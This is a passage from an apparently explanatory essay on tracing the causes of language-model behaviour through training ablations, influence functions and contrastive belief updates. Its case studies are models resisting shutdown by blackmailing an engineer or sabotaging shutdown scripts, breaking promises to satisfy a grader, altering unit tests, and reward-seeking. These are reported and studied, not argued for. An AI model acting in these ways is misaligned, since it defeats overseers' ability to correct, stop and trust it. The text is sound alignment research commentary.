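The instruction alone might explain this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins even if nothing in training favoured them. OpenAI therefore examined the reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give outputs with either word higher scores, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

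Goblins also appeared in replies without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked both during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if mentions went from 10 to 20 per thousand replies with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.2 to 0.4 per thousand without it. The same network produces both kinds of reply, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one context can also make them more likely in another.

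Developers also reuse a model's outputs as training data for later models. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company describes a feedback loop in which reward makes the tic more common, outputs containing it get into the fine-tuning data, and the next model learns it from that data.

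These measurements make the account plausible, but each of the company's inferences goes beyond them:

| Inference | Alternative that fits the same measurements | Test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature metaphors | It favoured playful writing, which happened to contain more creatures | Change only the creature word in an output and score both versions |
| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other replies | Another reward or dataset favoured creatures everywhere | Retrain without the Nerdy reward and count goblins in ordinary replies |
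| Reused outputs strengthened the habit | The reward alone would have produced as many goblins | Retrain with the reward but without the creature examples |

The alternative in the top row is Sober's distinction again. Training may have selected *for* playfulness, with selection *of* goblins as a result.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Making these changes together is a sensible way to stop the goblin mentions, but if they disappear from later models, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress them.

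### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed

The two retraining tests in the table are training ablations, in which researchers retrain a model without one ingredient, such as a dataset, a reward or a processing step, to see what changes. Kutasov and colleagues used them, along with other experiments, on a more serious problem. In the agentic misalignment evaluation, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations:

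- **Accidental reward.** The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had unintentionally encouraged such behaviour.
- **Spillover.** The behaviour had generalised from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- **A gap in safety training.** Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools. When the model worked as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in that situation.

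They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. On their account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and its training data includes plenty of science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. If so, the model should behave worse when it does not identify as Claude, the character that safety training shaped. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had another name, but it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

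Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then on generic chats. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

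These results show that better data can reduce the problem, but not that missing data caused it. Training on enough good stories might also correct a habit that came from a faulty reward, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

Further reinforcement learning offers a sharper test, because if the rewards were teaching models to blackmail, more training on them should make the problem worse. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents. Alignment improved even in the version without the documents. However, the researchers used only environments that target harmlessness, because these were the most likely to reduce misalignment. The result therefore counts against the idea that safety training accidentally rewarded misaligned behaviour, but it has little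 bearing on spillover from coding or other capability training. Retraining with and without the suspect environments would test for spillover more directly, and Kutasov and colleagues recommend ablations of this kind.

There is better evidence that the format of the safety training mattered. The researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to their chat environments but left the users' requests unchanged. The model's scores on the misalignment tests then improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. This makes sense if the earlier safety training failed to carry over partly because it looked so little like agentic work.

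The part of the diagnosis that attributes the behaviour to fiction is less certain. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in four open models. They identified patterns of internal activity that could produce it, then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these patterns most strongly. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a language model had written from the same content did. This shows that a document can closely resemble a behaviour without being enough to teach it. The experiment doesn't rule out the stories as a cause, though, because fine-tuning on a selection of documents is very different from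 pretraining on the whole web.

### Whether the reasons did the work

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of scenarios that tempt the assistant, which behaves well | 15% |
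| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, given how closely the scenarios in the middle rows resemble the tests. Selecting responses by their scores from the reward model used in Claude's ordinary training worked even worse. The researchers think this reward model, like Claude, had a poor grasp of what counts as appropriate behaviour in such situations, so the gap in safety training apparently affected both.

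To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction when it wrote them, for instance to respect established norms and be open about uncertainty, and then deleted the instruction before training. The assistant turned down the unethical option with or without the instruction. In an example written without it, an assistant for ship repairs analyses its goals at length, then declines to sabotage a rival because this "would compromise my integrity". In an example written with it, the assistant goes through each of its obligations and says that changing performance data would falsify records. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the assistant writes for the user, since the datasets contained no private reasoning.

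In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the conversations look much less like the tests. This makes the result more convincing, because training on near copies of a test can improve the score without correcting the underlying fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the temptation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment.

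Kutasov and colleagues then left out steps used to produce the advice dataset. Claude normally drafts and revises a user's dilemma, then writes a response and rewrites it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When they skipped revising the dilemmas, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Skipping the rewriting of responses raised it to 19%.

The researchers take these results to show that reasons matter more than actions. But rewriting a response to fit the constitution may correct the advice or make it more careful, as well as improving the explanation. They say themselves that it makes responses "higher quality". The comparison between 15% and 3% is more informative. The assistant resisted temptation in both datasets, so something besides the decision itself must have mattered. But the additional instruction still affected what the assistant did as well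 as how it explained itself. In the example about performance data, the assistant also plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

An experiment in the appendix suggests that how unexpected a response is also matters. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misalignment more when the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" in front of them. The instruction adds no ethical reason to the response but makes it less expected, so the effect is probably the reverse of inoculation prompting. If the probability of the good response falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the push towards it in the simplified calculation rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Claude wrote the responses with ethical reasoning under an instruction that was absent in training, so they too may have been less probable than its usual replies and changed the weights more for that reason.

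An experiment could separate these factors by using sets of responses that give the same advice at the same length and are about equally probable under the original model. One set would explain that blackmail wrongs the victim, another that blackmailers tend to get caught, and a third how to carry out the advice. If moral reasons are responsible for the effect, the first set should generalise best to tests in which nobody would find out. The closest existing test is Li and colleagues' comparison of explanations with equally long subrules, in which explanations worked better. So the reasons probably contributed to Anthropic's result, but these experiments can't show how much.

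### Estimating the effect of a single example

A training ablation needs a new training run for each ingredient. No developer could afford one for each of a million examples, so researchers try to estimate what removing an example would do. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a method from robust statistics and applied it to neural networks. The influence of a training example z on a query q is:

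I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- q is the output to explain, such as a reply in which a model asks not to be shut down.
- L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, a list of how that loss changes as each weight changes. ∇L(q) is the same list for the query. The raised T means that one multiplies the two sides together to get a single number.
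- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- I(z, q) is the rate at which the loss on the query changes as z gets slightly more weight in training. A negative number means that z made the query more likely.

Training on z changes the weights, and the formula estimates how that change affects q. The middle term accounts for the rest of the data. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z.

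If a network has a single weight, the gradient is −0.4 on z and −0.5 on q, and H is 2, then the influence is −(−0.5) × ½ × (−0.4), or −0.1. With 1,000 training examples, removing z should raise the loss on q by about 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. If the other examples constrain the weight ten times as strongly, H is 20 and the effect is a tenth as large.

For a large model, H is too big to write out or invert directly. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ numbers, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the table by calculating only its effect on the query's gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used a faster approximation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). It worked on models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they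 could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

One of Grosse and colleagues' queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was science fiction in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Other influential passages described a man close to death in a desert and someone struggling with chronic illness. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops and another about a coalition government. These two shared little with the query except words such as "continue" and "existing". Grosse and colleagues concluded that this kind of role-playing probably results from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

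The formula assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point of the loss, which is not true of language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates as describing only small changes near the model's final weights. They expect the estimates to miss larger changes, such as the formation of a complex new circuit. They also analysed only pretrained models, although the assistant that wrote the reply had been fine-tuned, so their results do not cover the contribution of reward.

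### Checking the estimates by retraining

An influence score is a prediction about retraining. Early results on language models were discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly across various tasks, and suggested that their earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate computation.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether highly ranked training examples contain the property they supposedly taught. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction, then used influence functions to trace what only the full model had learned back to its training examples. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples contained the construction. For sentences such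 as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, whereas a keyword search found the right construction every time. Many of the other examples were still relevant, since a model can learn something about "himself" from "The boy hurt his knee", but it would be a mistake to read the ranking as a list of direct demonstrations.

Attribution has worked better on preference data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data. The model had been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of accepted and rejected responses without a separate reward model. After DPO, it complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, whereas before it had almost always refused.

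Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity for the old and new replies, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their accepted and rejected responses matched. In some of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted responses by scoring candidates against a rubric, and nobody had intended it to favour compliance with such requests. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,341 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for an AI judge.

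Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs is harder to trace. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some responses that contained the answer. In three runs of a closely matched earlier version of the experiment, retraining without the boosted responses reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect. Retraining therefore identified the cause, but gradient-based attribution did not do so reliably. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs, and attribution results for individual responses changed when Nautiyal sampled new responses from the same model.

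Attribution methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could select the method that supports the claim they want to make and ignore negative results from the others.

### Where Olmo 3's values changed

Before looking for individual examples, developers can narrow the search by testing saved versions of a model from each stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* did this for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a later model in the OLMo family. The test uses 43,960 queries that each implicitly set two values against each other, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. An AI judge decides which value the model's reply favours, and the researchers use the results to rank 265 values.

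The ranking changed most during the supervised fine-tuning that made the model an assistant and during DPO. Safety-related values rose in the fine-tuning, which included datasets made to teach safety, and fell again in DPO. Reinforcement learning came last and changed the ranking very little. The researchers suggest this is because Olmo's reinforcement learning used only tasks with verifiable answers and no further preference data. DPO is also reinforcement in the broad sense, so the small effect of the last stage doesn't show that Olmo's values depend little on which outputs scored well.

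Part of the apparent change in values may be a change in how often the model refuses requests. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the test's reference answers are often refusals, so a model that refuses more often scores higher on many values at once. The researchers wrote a second version of the test that avoids refusals, and safety-related values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

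A ranking of training examples by influence cannot account for a value, because some example will rank first for any behaviour. After DPO, Olmo had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs, and the most influential training pair did favour complying over refusing. But the pair at the other end of the ranking favoured refusal, and the ranking doesn't explain why the model learned to comply despite that pair.

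*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* proposes predicting how a dataset will change a model's values before training on it. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes in most cases, but the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive, partly because a general shift towards or away from safety could explain much of the success. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests that many examples each contributed a little, so a developer might not be able to trace such a value to a few conversations.

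### When either of two datasets is enough

Suppose a company wants candid business advice and trains its model on both reviews of business plans and essays about honesty. It then retrains with every combination and counts how often the model warns people about bad plans. The numbers are invented:

| Training data | Rate of warnings |
|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 5% |
| Reviews only | 90% |
| Essays only | 90% |
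| Both | 92% |

If the company starts with both datasets, removing only the reviews lowers the rate by 2 points, and so does removing only the essays. The company might conclude that neither dataset matters much, although together they raised the rate by 87 points. The model's candour is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was sufficient to produce it.

One remedy is to average over the orders in which the company could add the datasets. The reviews and the essays each contribute 85 points if they are added first and 2 if they are added second, an average of 43.5. The two shares now add up to 87. But this requires a training run for every combination of datasets, and ten datasets have 1,024 combinations.

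Nautiyal's model had seen ten examples of the "frobnitz" answer in supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning started. In one run, it still gave the answer about 65% of the time after Nautiyal removed every boosted response, because the earlier examples had already taught it. Sindlinger and colleagues found similar redundancy in factual knowledge. They removed every sentence they could identify that linked the two names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one of them. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested, and all but 261 survived the removal. Some may have survived because the filter missed sentences, and others because the model could guess the answer from related facts.

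Influence functions share this weakness, since they estimate the effect of removing one example while keeping all the others. If a thousand conversations teach the same lesson, each may get a tiny score even if their combined effect is large. The model's references to goblins could also have had more than one sufficient cause. Removing the Nerdy reward might have achieved little while the fine-tuning data still contained many references to gremlins, so OpenAI had good reason to change both.

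The opposite mistake is to credit one factor with an effect that depends on several. Kutasov and colleagues write that rewriting the responses accounts for a 19-fold reduction in misalignment. In their ablation, they removed only this step and kept the rest of the process the same. The step might make hardly any difference if a better model wrote the first drafts, and they expect that newer models could combine some of the steps.

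### Why a complete history would not reveal the operating reason

Even if a developer could retrain as often as it liked and knew exactly what every example and score had contributed, that would not distinguish the two models that warn the soup seller, one for the sake of accuracy and the other to win approval. Both could have learned the habit from the same replies, and removing those replies from training would have prevented it in both, so the ablation gives the same result. Tracing has identified the source of the habit in the data, and scoring edited replies could identify the rewarded feature, but the developer still doesn't know whether its model warns for accuracy or approval.

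A model's training history can make some reasons for its behaviour less likely. If a model was already candid after pretraining, before any grader had scored it, a wish for the grader's approval is a poor explanation of how its candour began. The candour may still have come to depend on approval later.

The same problem affects the blackmail results. After training on the advice dataset, a model may decline to blackmail an engineer because blackmail would harm him, or it may recognise an ethical dilemma and produce the sort of analysis the dataset contained. Kutasov and colleagues can show that the dataset changed the behaviour, but that finding fits both explanations.

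It also weakens the inference from Hal to imitation. A model could learn from such stories to talk like an AI that fears being shut down, or to act in ways that keep it running, and the passage about Hal might be influential either way. The two would lead to different behaviour if the model learned that pleading makes engineers shut it down sooner. A model trying to keep running should then stop pleading, whereas one playing Hal could continue.

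## Testing reasons by changing what the model believes

A developer could convince its model that graders deduct points for criticising business plans. If the model has been warning soup sellers about their plans in order to score well, it should then stop. It should continue if it warns them because the plans lose money, since delivering the soup by courier still costs more than the sales bring in.

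Changing a model's beliefs can test whether it acts for a particular reason, in Davidson's sense. If an attitude and a belief together cause an action, changing the belief while the attitude stays the same should change the action, but changing an unrelated belief, such as one about the colour of the courier's bicycle, should not. The result is harder to interpret if the relevant belief is changed and the action stays the same. The model may not act on that consideration, but it may also have rejected the new belief, failed to recall it at the right moment, or had another reason that was enough by itself.

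### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, applied this logic to reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that earns high reward without representing a grader, as the agent that ran past the coin presumably did, is not reward-seeking in this sense. They also count evaluations and monitors as graders, so a model can seek reward after training has ended.

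Most of the experiments concern Python style. A program can build a list with a comprehension, which takes one line, or with a for-loop, which spells out the steps. Both work, so a model has little reason to prefer one unless it believes someone else does. The researchers also used the choice between single and double quotation marks, and the choice between catching errors and letting the program fail immediately.

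One experiment is to use synthetic documents to teach a model that graders reward comprehensions, then see whether it writes more of them. A reward-seeking model would, but so might a model that cares only about users, because it could infer that users like whatever graders reward. The documents might also make the model write more comprehensions simply by mentioning them.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports this kind of inference in early trials. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want its code to comply with EU law, and used comprehensions. Documents about any authority changed its behaviour by roughly the same amount, so the test could not show whom the model was trying to please.

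They therefore taught each model two conflicting preferences and trained a second copy on the reverse. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns that the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions. The grader gap is:

rate(f | G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(f | G wants not-f, D wants f)

- f is the feature, such as using comprehensions.
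- G is the grader and D is the rival authority.
- The rate is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature.

With invented rates, four models might give these results:

| What the model does | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
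| Leans towards users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Ignores both, but now thinks of comprehensions more often | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the second copy helps. Both copies' documents mention comprehensions, so a general increase cancels out. But a gap of zero could also mean that the model gives the grader and users equal weight. The gap measures only the difference between these two authorities, so it doesn't show how much weight the model gives to either one, or to anything the documents leave out.

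The researchers often report the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), because differences in percentage points become misleading near 0% and 100%. A rise from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds by 3.5, while a rise of only 3 points, from 96% to 99%, multiplies them by about 4.1.

### A gap that grew during training

Højmark and colleagues measured four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. The rival authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Each checkpoint required 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions.

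Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less. If the late model had simply become more responsive to anything it read about authorities, those gaps should have grown too.

The results vary a good deal around the average. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the increase was very likely real for every grader pair on short Python tasks, but on a coding task that included an ethical dilemma, there was only a 17% probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown. The researchers do not know why, but the model may recall the documents less often on some tasks.

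The late model mentioned the documents' claims in its reasoning more often than the early one, which could also explain part of the increase. The researchers repeated the analysis using only replies that recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and got none wrong. The average grader gap still rose, but on each of the ten tests they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early model's replies. The increase also appeared when they compared replies of similar length, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

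Another problem is that the models' written reasoning on the four original tests hardly ever mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. A model that remembers only that graders like single quotes faces no conflict between preferences, and it might use single quotes because it assumes users like them too. The contrastive design was meant to rule out that inference. The filter does not fully address this, because it keeps replies in which the model recalls only the grader's preference.

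Selective recall may be a sign of what a model cares about. When the researchers asked the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership about the preferences it had learned, it described the leadership's correctly almost every time but the EU law's only 27% of the time. A copy trained on the EU documents alone recalled them every time. The model could therefore learn the material, and its disposition to please the leadership seems to have affected what it remembered. A late o3 checkpoint might neglect users for a similar reason, but long training on graded code could also make graders come to mind more easily without making their approval a goal.

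### Promises that depend on the grader

Because a preference for quotation marks is harmless, Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other learned the reverse. In the test, an agent has to complete a programming task that requires a file-editing tool, but it gets permission to use the tool only if it promises a supervisor never to use it.

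The full results, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give these rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested only the late copy that broke 9% of its promises might conclude that training had produced a model that keeps its word. The other copy came from the same checkpoint and broke nearly nine promises in ten. If honesty had been the main reason the copies acted on, both should have kept most of their promises. If they had deferred to the leadership, the two rates should have been reversed.

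In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then works out that the grader's unit tests will fail unless it edits the file. It makes the promise and breaks it. The gap was also larger at the late checkpoint in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

The documents also did more than change beliefs about who wants what. Both early copies broke promises much less often than the early checkpoint had before reading them. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made promise-keeping more salient. The late copy that believed the grader wanted completion broke promises about as often as the late checkpoint had originally, which makes sense if that checkpoint already expected graders to reward a finished task.

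### Models with a known disposition

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers applied it to model organisms. They made these by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In the training examples, the model sided with its assigned authority, and its reasoning was rewritten so that pleasing this authority seemed to be its own aim. On short Python tasks, every organism had gaps in favour of the authority it was trained to please. In one comparison between the grader and users, the gap for the model trained to please the grader was 81 points.

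The organism trained to please users did less well on the other three tests, where it sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to the organism, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and training moved it towards users on every test, but not far enough. That seems plausible, but their interpretation relied heavily on knowing how they had trained the model. The organism may really have preferred the grader in those situations, in which case the tests measured its preference correctly and the researchers had mislabelled it.

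Models that learned to reward hack are a better test, because they acquired their disposition through reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two such models on programming tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured an average grader gap on comprehensions of 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for its reward-hacking version. For a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the gap increased from 2 points to 15.

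Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had a stronger tendency to reward hack, which fits these figures. The synthetic documents never mentioned altering tests, and a narrow habit of editing test files would not lead a model to build lists the way a grader prefers. The gpt-oss hacker had therefore probably learned something more general about satisfying graders.

Training on the documents weakened some of the dispositions the researchers wanted to measure. In a separate test, the organisms sided with their assigned authority in about 70% of cases before this training and in 37% to 46% afterwards. The gpt-oss reward hacker almost stopped editing test files, although it still made an impossible test pass in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the unmodified model. The gap therefore measures what is left of a disposition after further training, and could underestimate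 the original disposition.

### When the model doubts its prompt

Putting the preferences in the prompt would take much less work. The researchers tried this by telling models that graders reward double quotes and users prefer single ones, then swapped the two preferences. The models often ignored the information unless they were instructed to think about it.

With that instruction, the o3 checkpoints followed the grader in every version of the test. But when the preferences appeared in the system prompt or in a developer message, the early checkpoint had a larger grader gap than the late one, the opposite of the result with synthetic documents. Stating the preferences in the user's message gave mixed results.

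According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the most likely explanation is that the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested. A model that suspects it is being tested may choose against the grader because it thinks the evaluator wants it to. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make it respond less to anything in the prompt.

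It is somewhat circular to prefer the documents because they showed the increase the researchers expected. Prompts also recovered the correct preference when the researchers told a model whom to please, so a successful test on a known disposition does not settle which method to trust. Better evidence against prompts comes from GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favoured the grader over the two rivals by 19 and 40 points. Adding one line of metadata that hinted at a subtle bug changed these gaps to −9 and −5.

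An advantage of using documents is that the test itself need not mention any conflict. A model might still doubt what it has learned, so the researchers searched about 80,000 replies for such doubts. They found one suspicious reply, in which a reward hacker wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. AI graders selected which replies to read more closely, so the search could have missed others, and it could only detect doubts that the models wrote down. More capable models may recognise that somebody has altered their beliefs.

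### Why some models resisted shutdown

Experimenters can also change the scenario so that competing motives predict different behaviour. Palisade Research, for example, gave models a series of maths problems and then told them that asking for the next one would shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several of the thirteen models tested, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sabotaged the shutdown, based on more than 100,000 trials.

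One explanation is that the models want to survive. Another is that they want to finish the maths and cannot tell whether this takes priority over allowing the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, set out to separate these explanations in a similar environment at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different versions of the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

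| Scenario | If survival is the motive | If unclear priorities are the cause | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown notice interrupts the maths | Resistance | Resistance | 7% |
| A warning tells the model in advance to allow shutdown | Continued resistance | Less resistance | 84% |
| The instructions put shutdown before every other task | Continued resistance | Compliance | 100% |
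| As above, and a newer model will replace the wiped one | More resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| The order to shut down comes after the model submits its answers | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save answers or submit them early, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. But even after the advance warning, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. Its reasoning in these runs referred to completing the task or keeping its progress.

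OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version that put shutdown first, and they complied when the shutdown came after the maths. Palisade's own clarified instructions had left some resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those instructions in their environment and found them less effective than their own, so small differences in wording matter. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found that resistance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt.

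The experiment in which shutdown follows the maths is particularly informative because it keeps the original, less explicit instructions. Once the task is done, a model that only wanted to finish it has no reason to resist shutdown, but a model that wants to survive has as much reason as before. By contrast, when the instructions say that shutdown comes first, a model that wants to survive might still comply because it cares more about obeying an explicit order. The final experiment does not entirely rule this out either, since somebody still tells the model to shut down. The researchers accept that their results leave room for a mild preference for survival.

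A critic in the discussion of the post argued that the distinction is not very reassuring, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns the system off. A model that protects itself only to finish a task could therefore still become dangerous with a larger task. Someone replied that the distinction matters in practice. If resistance comes from a goal in the prompt, developers can change the prompt or add a rule that takes precedence, but this may fail if the model has a goal of its own that persists across conversations. The experiments are evidence about why the model resisted, while the critic's argument concerns how dangerous that reason could be in other circumstances.

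Another commenter pointed to the agentic misalignment evaluation, where most models still resorted to blackmail after the conflict was removed, when they had no explicit goal and the company said their replacement would have the same priorities. Some distrusted that claim, and others reasoned that self-preservation was critical. Unclear priorities between two tasks do not explain those cases well. A model may resist shutdown for different reasons in different situations, so the explanation for the maths environment may not apply elsewhere.

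Gemini also may not have believed the threat. It wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs after an advance warning. A model that takes the scenario for a puzzle might accept being wiped because it doesn't expect it to happen. So Gemini's perfect compliance in that version is weaker evidence about its desire to survive than it first appears.

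### Checkpoints, released models and the value of reward

The o3 results come from a single training run, before safety training, so the late checkpoint's 78-point gap is not an estimate of how the released o3 behaves. Safety training might reduce a model's dependence on the grader, or it might teach the model that graders also reward honesty. In the second case, the model would behave better in tests while remaining just as reward-seeking. Repeating the contrastive experiment on a released version would help distinguish these possibilities.

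The gap was 33 points in one of the two unmodified open-weight models and 2 points in the other, so we cannot assume that the gap disappears before release or that every model has a large one. This comparison is uncertain because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

The gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want a high score so that training doesn't change some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader.

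Another pair of beliefs could help separate these motives. Researchers could teach one copy that its scores will change its weights, and another that the same grader scores every reply but nobody will use the scores. A model that values approval should try to please the grader in both cases, while a model that wants to protect another goal from training should try only when it believes the scores will change its weights.

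## What mechanistic analysis and internal ablation show

One way to test why a model warns soup sellers is to teach it that graders dislike criticism, but this works only if the model believes what it was taught. Researchers can avoid relying on this by looking for the internal activity that corresponds to "somebody will grade this", suppressing it, and checking whether the warnings stop.

Work on a network's internals can support three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

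- **Representation:** while the model writes the warning, its internal activity carries information about a grader.
- **Dependence:** without that activity, the model would have replied differently.
- **Reinforcement:** during training, taking the grader into account made the warnings score better, and this is why the updates strengthened them.

A network can represent a concept that doesn't affect its behaviour, just as a proofreader can know that she gets paid on Friday without this affecting whether she corrects "teh". A behaviour can also depend on a concept that played no part in its reinforcement. For example, a child might start brushing her teeth to earn stickers and later keep doing it to avoid fillings.

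### Finding a concept in the network

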